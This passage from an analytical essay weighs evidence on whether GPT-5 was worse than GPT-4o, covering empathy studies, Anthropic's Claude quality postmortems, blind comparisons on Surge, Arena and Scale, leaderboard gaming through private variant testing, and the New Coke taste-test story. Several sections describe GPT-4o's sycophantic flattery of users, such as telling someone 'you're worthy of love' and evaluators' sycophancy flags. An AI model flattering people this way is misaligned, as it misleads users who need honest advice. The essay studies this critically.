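and the 95% confidence interval runs from GPT-4o being ahead by about 0.13 points to GPT-5-mini being ahead by about 0.33. This calculation treats the 70 conversations as independent, although they are repeated runs of only 14 scripts, so the uncertainty about other conversations is probably greater. Still, the study is fairly good evidence against a large GPT-4o advantage on this scale.

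The scale is a bigger problem than the statistics. The median empathy score was 9 out of 10 for all three models, which leaves little room for one to stand out. Two models could both get a 9 and still feel quite different to talk to. All three were also instructed to be warm, so the test was a poor measure of how warm each one is without that instruction.

Nobody had checked the AI judge's scores against those of human clinicians, either. The Keemans acknowledge this and cite research in which apologetic wording alone could swing AI judges' safety preferences by up to 98%. The scoring platform belongs to Keido Labs, a company that Michael Keeman founded, so he has a commercial interest in people trusting the platform. It is somewhat reassuring that the result contradicted what the Keemans expected and that no AI company funded the work.

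The study also compared an earlier version of the model people missed with a small model from the same family as the one they disliked. The Keemans describe GPT-5-mini as the default for free ChatGPT users, but they tested the API version, which, according to OpenAI's system card, is a small reasoning model that succeeds o4-mini. Most protesters would instead have used the faster GPT-5 model. The study's GPT-4o dated from August 2024, and OpenAI was still updating ChatGPT's GPT-4o in April 2025.

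If empathy was unchanged, something else must explain why GPT-4o felt different. The Keemans suggest that its replies varied more and that people remembered the occasional very good one. This explanation is plausible, but their data offer little support for it. They found significant differences in how much the models varied in crisis detection, reliability and the overall score, but not in empathy. The empathy scores of o4-mini varied even more than GPT-4o's, yet users did not become as attached to it. The Keemans reply that few people used o4-mini for conversation, which may be true, but their explanation remains untested.

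OpenAI's later work suggests that people who found the original GPT-5 unhelpful in a crisis may have had a valid complaint. In October 2025, after consulting more than 170 mental health experts, OpenAI reported that an updated version of ChatGPT's default model gave 65 to 80% fewer replies that fell short of its standards for users in distress. OpenAI compared two versions of GPT-5, so the result can't establish that GPT-4o was any better.

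### Complaints that proved right

In August 2025, users of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, began to report that its answers had got worse. Anthropic at first had trouble telling these reports from the usual complaints. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (Anthropic, 2025) confirmed that the users were right and traced the problem to three bugs in the systems that run the model.

The first bug sent some requests for Anthropic's Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. It began on 5 August and at first affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made the bug far more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. The other two bugs appeared in late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code. The other disrupted how the model chose its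 next word, sometimes excluding the most likely one.

These percentages understate how badly some users were affected, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, the user's follow-up messages usually went there too. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misdirected. Other users saw nothing wrong, so public reports conflicted.

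Anthropic admitted, in a passage Willison reproduced, that "the evaluations we ran simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading conversations that users had not reported. Anthropic added that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, and promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve real users.

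A noisy test would not have helped much. Suppose a model normally gets 80% of 1,000 test questions right, and a bug ruins 0.8% of its answers. The score falls to about 79.4%, and random variation between runs can easily be that large. But a user whose requests all go to the wrong server for an afternoon can easily notice the problem. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), an entry in its public incident log, credits detailed community reports with helping to isolate the bugs.

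More evaluations may not be enough. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quoted the software developer Mike Hearn, who was surprised by the apparent lack of unit tests, which are small automated checks on individual pieces of code.

Claude Code users complained again in the spring of 2026. Some cancelled their subscriptions, and a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks", as Fortune (2026) reported. Users also said they felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's responses. In April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* confirmed that three changes had made the product worse:

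- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because the tool sometimes thought for so long that it seemed to have frozen. It reversed the change on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it tried to save computation by clearing Claude's old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared the reasoning on every later turn as well, so Claude kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
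- On 16 April, it told Claude to write no more than 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, no more than 100 in a final answer. It withdrew the instruction four days later.

Each of the three changes got past Anthropic's tests for a different reason. The tests detected a slight loss of intelligence before the first change, and the company accepted it in exchange for speed, but users turned out to care more about intelligence. The second change introduced a bug that code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff all missed, partly because an unrelated change in how the tool displayed reasoning hid it in most sessions. The third showed no problems in several weeks of testing. Anthropic found a 3% drop on one evaluation only when it ran a broader set.

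That last change came out on the same day as a new model, Claude Opus 4.7. Anyone who judged Opus 4.7 by its first four days in Claude Code was also judging the instruction to be brief. The same confusion can arise whenever a company replaces a model and changes the product around it at the same time, as OpenAI did when it introduced GPT-5 with a router.

The Decoder commented that apparent declines in a model often turn out to be changes in the tools or infrastructure around it. But these cases can't show how often complaints are justified, because companies that investigate and find no bug usually have nothing to publish. The Claude complaints were about faults in a service rather than the retirement of a model, so they aren't evidence that GPT-5 was worse than GPT-4o. The Claude cases do show that good test results are a poor reason for a developer to dismiss its users' complaints.

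### When the format changes

An earlier dispute shows the opposite risk, that a test can make a change in behaviour look like a loss of ability. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Many users already suspected that the model had declined, and the paper seemed to confirm this.

On 50 easy programming problems, the share of answers that ran and passed the tests fell from 52% for the March version to 10% for the June version. The June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, which help a website display it but stop it from running. When the researchers removed everything that wasn't code, the March version scored 52% and the June version scored 70%. The June version wrote better programs but didn't follow the instruction to give only the code. Software built around the March version's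 format would have stopped working.

The mathematics result was more contentious. In the study's first version, the researchers asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and every number was. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tried 500 numbers that were not prime. They reported in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "not prime". They concluded that neither version could do the task, and that the March version had looked good because of the numbers chosen.

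Chen and colleagues later added 500 non-prime numbers, and accuracy still fell from 84% to 51%. The two teams probably disagree because they used different numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor left out any number with a factor below 30, whereas Chen's team drew from all non-primes between 1,000 and 20,000, many of which are easy to rule out because they are divisible by 2 or 5. The March version could apparently identify some of these by working through the steps. The June version usually gave a one-word answer even when asked to think step by step. Without that request, the March version got only 60% right, so most of the decline came from the June version not following the instruction.

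Better formatting could also make a model look more capable. In a test that required the model to look things up on Wikipedia, GPT-4's score rose from 1% to 38%. In at least one case, the March version had found the right answer but written it in a form that the surrounding software couldn't read. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, OpenAI conceded in July 2023 that performance on some tasks might have worsened even though most of its metrics had improved.

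### Tone, rapport and routine

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability, which they expected to stay much the same between updates, from its behaviour, which can change a great deal. They still don't dismiss complaints, because people spend a long time learning how to get good results from a model. AI as Normal Technology calls it "little comfort" to hear that an ability is still there if users now have to find a new way to bring it out.

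Standard tests are good for confirming complaints about things with a checkable answer, such as invented facts, broken code or ignored instructions. On these, there is little evidence that GPT-5 was generally worse than GPT-4o. The tests are less useful for judging whether it was worse for a particular person's routine. A writer may have spent a year learning which prompts made GPT-4o produce good dialogue, and a public benchmark won't contain those prompts. In principle, someone could test this by collecting users' saved prompts, running them on both models and checking whether the results still worked, much as Chen and colleagues did with code. Each kind of use would need a separate test.

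A researcher can confirm that GPT-5's tone was more reserved by counting emojis or measuring sentence length, but these measurements can't determine whether the change was for the worse, because some people want a chatty assistant and others find one exhausting. OpenAI's sycophancy score depends on what OpenAI considers too agreeable, and a user who disagrees with that standard has not made a factual mistake.

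Rapport is the hardest to test, because it takes months to develop. One of the users quoted by Lai wrote that GPT-4o "isn't just output" but continuity and trust. Every conversation in the Keemans' study started with no history and ended after ten messages, and the user's messages were scripted, so they never responded to what the model said. A model could do well in that study and still be bad at picking up a running joke or remembering how someone likes to hear bad news.

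## Blind side-by-side comparisons of old and new models

Blind comparisons can test whether people found GPT-5 less pleasant to talk to than GPT-4o, which benchmarks can't establish. Participants see replies from both models without the models' names and choose the one they prefer. Several groups ran blind comparisons of GPT-5 in the weeks after its launch. The results against GPT-4o were close and didn't all favour the same model.

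### Surge AI's study

The most careful comparison came from Surge AI, which paid 490 vetted evaluators to judge 850 conversations. The evaluators wrote their own prompts on subjects where a model's personality matters, such as venting, casual chat and sensitive life advice. Surge left out science and advanced reasoning. GPT-4o and GPT-5 both replied to each prompt, labelled A and B in random order. The evaluators rated each reply on 13 points, including length, tone and emotional intelligence, explained their ratings in writing, and then chose between the two. The work took 750 hours, or about 53 minutes per conversation, far longer than most people spend on a thumbs-up rating.

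Surge also picked suitable versions of both models. Its GPT-4o was the version that, according to Willison (2025), gave developers the model used in ChatGPT, whereas the Keemans had tested an older fixed version. Its GPT-5 was the chat model rather than the slower reasoning model.

The evaluators preferred GPT-4o in 48% of conversations and GPT-5 in 43%, with ties in the other 9%. Without the ties, GPT-4o won 52.7% of the remaining conversations. It is unclear how Surge counted ties, because the options in its appendix include no plain tie, only "unsure" answers that lean one way or the other.

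The Elo scale, which comes from chess, is a common way to express such results. If one model is rated d points above another, it should win this share of their decided contests:

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula in different units. A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time, and a lead of 400 means winning 91%. GPT-4o's 52.7% corresponds to

400 × log10(0.527/0.473) ≈ 19 points

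which is a small lead, and it may not be real. The standard error of the gap between 48% and 43% is

√((0.48 + 0.43 − 0.05²)/850) ≈ 0.033

so the 5-point gap is only about 1.5 standard errors. If people had no preference overall, a gap at least this big would appear by chance about one time in eight. Even that assumes that all 850 conversations were independent, when 490 people produced them and some must have judged more than one. Surge would have needed about 1,400 conversations for the same gap to pass the usual test of significance. In its conclusion, Surge calls the result a "clear preference" for GPT-4o, but an earlier line in the same write-up, that evaluators "slightly preferred" it, is closer to the truth. The data do make a landslide unlikely, since the 95% confidence interval runs from GPT-5 being ahead by about 1 point to GPT-4o being ahead by about 11.

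The evaluators flagged sycophancy less often in GPT-5's replies than in GPT-4o's, but this doesn't show how much of GPT-4o's appeal was flattery. They were to tick a box if they thought sycophancy was a *problem*, so an evaluator who enjoyed being flattered would have had no reason to tick it.

The evaluators' written explanations are more informative. One evaluator complained of having no luck with dating, and GPT-4o answered with lines like "you're worthy of love, just as you are". The evaluator preferred GPT-5, which suggested working on self-awareness and asking trusted friends for feedback. Another evaluator found GPT-5's advice useful and clear but felt it had missed the "vulnerability and yearning" in the prompt, whereas GPT-4o had responded like a friend. Even with that explanation, it is hard to tell whether the second preference reflects a taste for flattery or for good listening.

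Some findings don't fit the popular picture of a warm old model and a cold new one. Evaluators often felt that GPT-4o was trying to finish the conversation in one reply, and one described it as "just trying to get me to go away". GPT-5 asked more follow-up questions, which made it seem like a better listener. Evaluators also flagged more than half of both models' replies as robotic, though they flagged GPT-4o's less often.

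Surge sells human evaluations and training data to AI developers, so it benefits if they believe personality needs more human testing. It paid for the study itself, and it has no obvious business reason to favour one OpenAI model over another.

### The blind-vote website

In the same month, an anonymous developer built a website where anyone could compare the two models. According to VentureBeat (2025), visitors chose 5, 10 or 20 rounds, and in each round they saw two replies to the same prompt and picked one. At the end, the site showed them which model they had preferred. A slight majority of the people who posted their results on social media preferred GPT-5.

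The developer had instructed both models to give short replies without formatting, because otherwise it was "too easy to see which one is which". This was a sensible way to keep the test blind, but it also removed the expansive replies that GPT-4o's fans liked, which were part of what people were arguing about. The result therefore shows only which model's short, unformatted replies users preferred.

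The developer's remark applies to other blind tests too. Someone who has talked to GPT-4o every day for a year may well recognise it by its emojis and eager tone, and the test is then no longer blind for them. Surge kept the models' ordinary style, so some of its evaluators may have guessed which model was which.

Self-reported results are also a poor sample. A GPT-5 supporter might enjoy posting a win for GPT-5, while a protester who unexpectedly preferred GPT-5 might keep quiet, or might post because the result was surprising. Individual results were also noisy. A visitor with no preference would finish ten rounds with a score of 7–3 or more lopsided about one time in three. A visitor who preferred GPT-4o 60% of the time would be told that they preferred GPT-5 about one time in six.

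VentureBeat reported that technical users tended to prefer GPT-5, while people who used AI for emotional support, creative work or casual conversation often still chose GPT-4o. This fits Surge's result, since Surge tested only personal and casual topics, while the website also included technical ones. But both leads are so small that the two results may not conflict.

### GPT-4o and GPT-5 on Arena

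Arena, which was called LMArena in 2025, has far more votes than either of these tests. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor picks a winner or declares a tie. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

*Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang) explains how Arena turns these votes into ratings. Each vote becomes a row of data with a 1 for the model on the left, a −1 for the model on the right, and zeros for all the others. A logistic regression, a standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, then finds the scores that best predict which model won. This allows comparisons between models that never met, because if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A will score above C. Arena fixes one old model at 1,114 points and measures the rest relative to it. Models whose confidence intervals overlap can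 share a rank.

GPT-5 topped the text leaderboard at its launch, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT-5 beats Gemini and Grok in tests*, but most ChatGPT users were getting a different model, the chat model. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that the chat model joined the leaderboard separately on 15 August 2025. By mid-October, it ranked well below GPT-4o in LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview*. The table also gives the positions more than a year later, when the leaderboard covered 427 models (Arena, 2026).

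| Model | Text, October 2025 | Questions about images, October 2025 | Text, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025 version) | Joint 2nd | Joint 1st | 101st |
| GPT-5 chat model | Joint 10th | Joint 3rd | 126th |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | Joint 2nd | Outside the top ten | 113th |

A rank of 10th meant that nine models were ahead of GPT-5's chat model by more than the margin of error. GPT-4o was almost certainly one of them, since it had one of the highest scores and about 40,000 votes. So Arena's voters, who had no stake in the protest while voting, preferred the old model's answers to those of its replacement as most people's default.

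The gap in scores was small despite the difference in rank. On questions about images, GPT-4o had 1,234 points and the GPT-5 chat model had 1,212. A 22-point lead means winning about 53% of the time, almost exactly what Surge found. On the text leaderboard, only 17 points separated first place from the last model in the top ten, so a model could fall several places by losing slightly more often.

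The order had not changed by November 2026. GPT-4o was slightly above the standard version of GPT-5.1, in 106th place, although GPT-5.1 with high reasoning was 79th. By then, OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o from its API, so its comparisons with newer models depend heavily on how each did against shared opponents.

GPT-5's chat model did much better on a rival site run by Scale AI, another company that supplies data to AI developers. Scale AI's chat application occasionally interrupts a conversation to offer a second reply from a different model. In the company's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), the GPT-5 chat model ranked first in September, 44 points ahead of GPT-4.1. GPT-4o was not on the list, so the ranking doesn't show whether users would have chosen it over GPT-5.

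Scale's users also reversed Arena's ranking of GPT-5's high-reasoning version above its chat model. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* reported in a follow-up that, on Scale's site, the chat model tied for first out of 22 models, the high-reasoning version tied for last, and GPT-5 did worse the more it reasoned. Scale suspected that interrupting real chats had caused this, so it also asked annotators to write prompts to test the models. GPT-5 with medium reasoning still lost to every opponent except o4-mini.

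Both sites are large, run blind comparisons and use the same formula, but the version of GPT-5 that people prefer differs between them. A statement such as "people prefer GPT-5 in blind tests" needs to specify the version of GPT-5, the people and the prompts.

### Length, formatting and tone

People tend to vote for longer answers. On Scale's site, replies that were 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) shorter than the alternative won 20% of the time, while those 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Users also preferred replies with more formatting and replies that took longer to load. Scale guesses that people took the delay as a sign of careful thought.

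Arena corrects for length and formatting with a method called style control. Li and colleagues added the difference in length between the two answers to the regression, much like another competitor with its own rating. They divided this difference by the combined length, so a 20-token gap counts far more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. They did the same for headings, bold text and lists. Each model's score then estimates how it would do against an answer of the same length and format. Of these features, length had the largest effect. After the correction, the small model GPT-4o mini fell below most of the leading models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

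In its August 2025 log, Arena treated ranking without style control as an exception for its search leaderboard. The October text rankings therefore probably used style control, so longer answers and more bullet points would not fully explain GPT-4o's lead over the GPT-5 chat model.

Tone has a similar effect. Arena had an AI model classify the tone of replies and found that "very positive" ones beat neutral ones 64% of the time. That is a lead of about 100 Elo points, five times GPT-4o's lead in the Surge study. Neutral replies lost to every other tone except mildly negative ones. When Arena controlled for tone and emojis, some effusive models such as Grok 3 dropped and the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose.

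OpenAI had deliberately made GPT-5 less effusive and less likely to use emojis. If Arena's pattern applies to GPT-5, this change should have lost it votes even if its answers were otherwise as good or better. This is some evidence that people missed GPT-4o's manner more than its ability, but it isn't strong, because the 64% is only a correlation. Cheerful replies may be more common on prompts where that model was going to win anyway. Li and colleagues make the same point about length, since a longer answer may win because it explains more.

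Correcting for tone is also debatable in this case. Someone who wants to know which model is better at physics can reasonably treat emojis as noise. But the protesters were complaining about tone, so a rating that removes its effect would leave out the difference they objected to.

### Private testing

The best-known criticism of Arena is that large companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 private models that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

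Picking the best of several scores inflates a model's rating because every score is partly luck. To show this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models in between. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but a company that picks the highest of many scores is exploiting that noise. With margins of error like those, around 21 points either way, the best of 27 identical models would score about 21 points too high on average.

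Singh and colleagues and Arena disagree about how much testing many variants raises a score in practice. Singh and colleagues mention a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from testing 20 in another, which can't both describe the same simulation. Arena objected that these numbers depended on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes came in. Arena is right that new votes remove the gain due to luck, provided the site keeps collecting them.

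For GPT-4o and GPT-5, the effect is probably small. OpenAI made both models and had the same opportunity to select the best version of each, and GPT-4o's score was based on far more than 3,000 votes. According to Arena, OpenAI had also run fewer private tests in early 2025 than Cohere. GPT-5's first place on launch day is more doubtful, because Arena must have collected those votes before the release.

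Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) still allows companies to test several unreleased versions of a model anonymously, but Arena marks a score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model. Arena also shares conversation data from these tests with the companies.

Access to the data may matter more than lucky scores. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received about 20% of all Arena data. When they trained a model with increasing amounts of Arena data, its win rate on a related benchmark rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena pointed out that an AI judge, not human voters, had scored that benchmark. Arena doesn't object to companies training for its votes. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, it said it was a "positive thing" if its data "helps models optimize for millions of people's preferences". Such training is only positive if a quick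 vote captures what people will want from a model they use every day.

### Who votes, and for how long

Arena's voters chose to visit a website for comparing AI models, which makes them unusual. LMArena (2025) analysed 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025 and found that about a third of the prompts were "hard" and slightly more than half were in English. Scale has published more about its users, whose median age was 31. Of these users, 89% had a college degree and only 7% were 55 or older. Most took part in three or fewer comparisons. Lonely retirees like the one in the Keemans' scripts and teenagers who talk to ChatGPT after school would not be well represented among these users.

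Arena tries to remove bad votes by filtering out people whose voting patterns look arbitrary and conversations in which the user tries to make a model reveal its name. These filters can't correct for the missing preferences of people who never visit the site.

The conversations are short, too. About 70% of the votes in LMArena's analysis were the first in their session. Visitors could continue after voting, but the site then switched to two new models and gave them the winning answer as context. A voter could therefore spend an hour on Arena and use each model for only a few minutes.

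Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better in votes cast later in a session and Google's Gemini models did worse, while GPT-4o's results barely changed. This is slight evidence against the idea that GPT-4o's appeal emerges only in long conversations, but later votes on Arena are a poor substitute for months of use because the earlier replies had usually come from other models.

Since March 2026, Arena has also turned about 10% of ordinary one-model chats into blind comparisons partway through. It found that people favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies, and it now adjusts the scores to remove this advantage. Similarly, in 2025 the Gemini models lost less ground when the earlier answer had come from another Gemini model. The cause could simply be a consistent style, or a model may continue a conversation better when the earlier text resembles its own. Removing this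 advantage makes sense when ranking models, but continuity may be a large part of the decision for someone considering whether to leave GPT-4o after a year.

### What blinding removes

A voter who doesn't know which model wrote an answer can't punish OpenAI for taking GPT-4o away or favour GPT-5 because of its launch publicity. Habit also has less influence, though a regular user may still prefer a familiar style without recognising it. If the protest had been entirely about resentment and habit, GPT-4o should have had no advantage in blind tests.

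Surge and Arena both found a slight preference for GPT-4o over GPT-5's chat model. Only the website, which had removed much of GPT-4o's style, leaned toward GPT-5. This is weak evidence that people liked something about GPT-4o besides its familiarity, but a win rate of around 53% can't explain the anger on its own. The result also counts against the short-exposure explanation, because GPT-5's chat model didn't clearly win the brief tests.

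People could still have strong and opposite preferences that average out to 53%. Surge's evaluators judged fewer than two conversations each on average, far too few to distinguish a strong preference for one model from a liking for a particular reply. The blind-vote website's 20-round option came closer to a useful design. A researcher who had each person complete that many rounds with their own prompts, and who collected all the results instead of only those people chose to post, could find out how many users consistently preferred GPT-4o and whether they were the ones protesting.

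Blind tests through the API also miss the effects of ChatGPT's router, which picked the model that answered when users chose "GPT-5". The researcher Ethan Mollick complained, in a post that Willison reproduced, that this was sometimes the best AI available and sometimes one of the worst. On launch day the router broke, and Altman admitted that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result. People who judged GPT-5 that day had a legitimate complaint that neither Surge's evaluators nor Arena's voters could have noticed.

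Side-by-side comparisons also leave out the effect of repeated use. Surge's evaluators liked the way GPT-5 ended its replies by offering to do something more, such as drafting a note to a friend. They also noticed that the offers were formulaic and very often began with "If you like, I can". An evaluator who read one or two of these could reasonably take them as a sign of interest, but a daily user would have read hundreds within months.

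## Taste tests, longer use and New Coke

Food and drink companies have dealt with the gap between first impressions and daily use for decades. Tests that give people a few sips in a booth don't always agree with tests that send them home with a supply. The usual example is New Coke, a sweeter Coca-Cola that won blind tests and then provoked a national protest in 1985. The similarity to GPT-5 is obvious, but New Coke is weaker evidence against brief tests than people usually assume.

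### What happened to New Coke

Coca-Cola's share of the American cola market fell from 60% after the Second World War to less than 24% by 1983. Some of that share went to Pepsi, which is sweeter than Coke. In the Pepsi Challenge, a promotion that began in 1975, PepsiCo's staff set up tables in shopping centres and offered people two white cups, one of Coke and one of Pepsi. More people chose Pepsi. The Pepsi cup was usually marked M and the Coke cup Q, so some people may have chosen Pepsi because they preferred the letter. But Coca-Cola ran its own blind tests and got the same result.

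The company then developed a sweeter formula, which beat both Pepsi and the original Coke in blind tests. Even in the Southeast, where Coke was strongest, tasters narrowly preferred the new formula, and their preference grew when they learned that it was also a Coca-Cola product. Most tasters said they would buy it if it were sold as Coke, but about 10 to 12% were angry at the idea and said they might stop drinking Coke. In focus groups, these objectors made the other participants more negative too. Management put more weight on its surveys, which were more favourable.

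Coca-Cola rejected the idea of selling the new drink alongside the old one. Its bottlers were already complaining about having to add other new products. The company launched New Coke on 23 April 1985 and stopped making the original the same week.

At first, sales rose 8% compared with a year earlier, and three quarters of the people surveyed said they would buy New Coke again. But the company also received more than 40,000 calls and letters of complaint, and by mid-June sales had levelled off. On 11 July, 79 days after the launch, Coca-Cola announced that the original would return as Coca-Cola Classic. By the end of the year Classic was far ahead of New Coke, whose market share fell to 3%.

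Popular accounts of New Coke usually leave out the blind taste tests. Gay Mullins, a retiree in Seattle, led the best-known protest group and tried to sue Coca-Cola. In two informal blind tests, he either couldn't tell the colas apart or preferred New Coke. In 1987 the *Wall Street Journal* asked 100 randomly selected cola drinkers for their favourite. Most said Pepsi, nearly all the rest said Classic, and only two said New Coke. When the same people tasted all three blind, New Coke came out slightly ahead of Pepsi, and many were angry to learn they had not picked their usual brand. New Coke's narrow lead among 100 people could be luck, but many more than two of them evidently liked its taste.

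### Why people rejected it

In *Blink* (2005), the journalist Malcolm Gladwell blamed the sip test. A sweet drink tastes good at first but can become cloying over a whole can, so a company that relies on sip tests will make its drinks too sweet. Gladwell quoted Carol Dollard, a former product developer at PepsiCo, who had often seen a sip test give one result and a home-use test "the exact opposite". In a home-use test, people use a product at home, ideally for days or weeks, before they rate it.

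New Coke's sales started well and stalled after about seven weeks, as we would expect if it was pleasant to sip but tiresome to drink. But Mullins had founded his group by 28 May, only five weeks after the launch. New Coke also kept selling well in the West while many Southerners rejected it, and it seems unlikely that this difference arose because Southerners tired of the sweetness faster.

Pepsi's sales are a bigger problem for Gladwell's explanation. By the early 1980s Pepsi was outselling Coke in supermarkets, where people buy cola to drink at home. Coke kept its overall lead through vending machines and fast-food restaurants, which often sell only one brand. Price and advertising also affect supermarket sales, but if a sweeter cola puts people off over a whole can, Pepsi should not have been outselling Coke there.

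The marketing researcher Robert Schindler argued in 1992 that the real cause was social influence, and that the focus groups had predicted it. In his account, a small group of angry customers made other people reluctant to admit that they liked the new drink. Donald Keough, Coca-Cola's president, recalled overhearing someone at a country club who liked New Coke but would be "damned if I'll let Coca-Cola know that". The order of events fits this explanation well, since most customers accepted the drink at first and sales stalled only after the protest had spread. But Keough had an interest in believing that people secretly liked his company's product. Social pressure is also a less convincing explanation for what people buy to drink at home, and after July they overwhelmingly bought Classic.

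Keough blamed a "deep and abiding emotional attachment to original Coca-Cola" that the company's research had missed. Laboratory evidence suggests that attachment to a brand can change which drink people choose. In 2004, the neuroscientist Samuel McClure and colleagues found that people split about evenly between unlabelled cups of Coke and Pepsi. In another part of the experiment, both cups contained Coke, but only one had a Coke label. The researchers told people that the unlabelled one might contain either cola, and people strongly preferred the labelled cup. A Pepsi label had no comparable effect. Blind tests remove the label's influence. That makes sense for comparing two liquids but not for predicting what customers will buy, because customers see the can.

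Attachment and social influence together explain New Coke better than the sip test does. Carlton Curtis, Coca-Cola's head of corporate communications, came to believe that customers minded losing the old drink more than they minded the taste of the new one. That is close to the loss-of-choice reading of the GPT-4o protest. But Coke drinkers went back to the old product and stayed, while most of ChatGPT's paying users did not go back to GPT-4o. Going back was much easier for Coke drinkers, because McDonald's returned to the original almost at once and shops sold it to everyone, whereas GPT-4o was a menu option for subscribers.

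People who choose New Coke in a blind test but Classic in a shop are loyal to something other than the flavour. Going back to the old product for good is therefore poor evidence that the new one was worse.

### Tasting in a booth and drinking at home

Brief taste tests could mislead even if they didn't cause New Coke's failure. Researchers generally assume that home tests give more relevant results. *The Impact of Mood, Familiarity, Acceptability, Sensory Characteristics and Attitude*, a study of chocolate, explains that people at home judge from "a stabilised use rather than a first impression". Several groups have checked this assumption by testing the same foods at home and at a test site.

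The clearest finding is that people give higher scores at home. Shi, Stelick and colleagues (2021) pooled 28 comparisons in *On the validity of longitudinal comparisons of central location consumer testing results*, almost all of them on a nine-point scale, and found that home scores were 0.41 points higher on average. The comparisons came from only a handful of articles, so they are not fully independent. In one of those articles, Boutrolle and colleagues (2007) concluded that the effect of location depends on the product.

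A difference of 0.41 points is large compared with the differences between similar products. For *Exploring differences between central located test and home use test*, Wendin, Åström and Ståhlbröst (2015) had consumers rate five flavoured chocolate bars. The averages ran from 5.4 to 5.9 at a central test site and from 6.0 to 6.6 at home, so the least popular bar at home scored higher than the most popular one at the test site. A company that tested its old bar at a test site and its new one at home could easily mistake the effect of testing at home for an improvement in the recipe. But if every bar gains about the same amount at home, a company that tests all its bars in one place will choose the same bar in either setting.

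Other studies found smaller effects or none:

- Hersleth, Ueland and colleagues (2005), in *Consumer acceptance of cheese, influence of different testing conditions*, had 87 people rate six cheeses in a laboratory, at a central site and at home. The setting had no significant effect, perhaps because people already knew what they thought of cheese.
- Pound and Duizer (2000) tested chocolate in four settings, including people's homes, and also found no effect, according to *Virtual Reality and Immersive Environments on Sensory Perception of Chocolate Products*.
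- Kennedy, Stewart‐Knox and colleagues (2004), in *The influence of context upon consumer sensory evaluation of chicken‐meat quality*, found that people liked the flavour and texture of chicken more at home than in a laboratory. Their ratings were also more consistent at home.

A reversal requires one product to gain more than another. Shi and colleagues found an uneven shift in their own experiment, in which 79 people rated three snack bars in a booth and at home, at least a week apart. The chocolate bar scored 0.46 points higher at home, but location made no significant difference across the three bars as a whole. If one bar scores 6.5 in the booth and another scores 6.3, a 0.46-point gain at home for the second bar alone would put it ahead. The same gain would not be enough if the second bar started a full point behind.

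The pooled figure can't show how often this happens, because it compares each food only with itself, not with competitors. The individual studies mostly report higher scores at home or no change, not a different winner in each setting. Dollard may well have seen many reversals, since companies rarely publish their tests and often compare products that are nearly alike. But chance would produce some of those reversals. If 52% of people truly prefer one cola, two tests of 100 people each will have opposite winners about four times in ten, even if both are in the same room.

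These studies also test Gladwell's claim less directly than they seem to, because many changed where people ate but not how much or for how long. In the snack-bar experiment, the home test was a single session of about 20 minutes with the same questions as the booth test. It could detect the effect of sitting comfortably on a sofa, but not that of eating the same bar every day for a month.

Yoon, Kwak and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Test Location and Sample Number on the Liking Ratings*, came a little closer. People in the laboratory ate small portions of vegan instant noodles one after another, while those at home got a whole packet of each product and could try only one a day. The full portion made no significant difference to how much people liked the main product overall. For the noodles, the number of products in the test mattered more than the location, especially in the laboratory,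 where one product could affect the taste of the next. Participants chose which version of the test to join, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

Sweetness can keep its appeal outside the laboratory. In *Effects of Cognitive Style and Evaluation Context on Hedonic and Sensory Perception* (2026), people rated café lattes in a sensory booth, a real café and a simulated one. The sweetened drinks scored higher overall than the unsweetened ones, and three of the four sweetened drinks scored higher in the real café than in the booth.

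Studies of repeated eating offer better evidence that liking can fade. Zandstra and colleagues (2000) had 105 people eat a meat sauce at home once a week for ten weeks. Those who got the same flavour every time became noticeably more bored and liked the sauce less. Those who could choose among three flavours each week showed only a slight decline, and those who got varied flavours without a choice fell in between. A sauce that wins a single tasting could therefore disappoint a family that eats it every week. But this doesn't show that the family would come to prefer a rival sauce, because they might tire of the rival just as quickly.

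### Comparing two products and living with one

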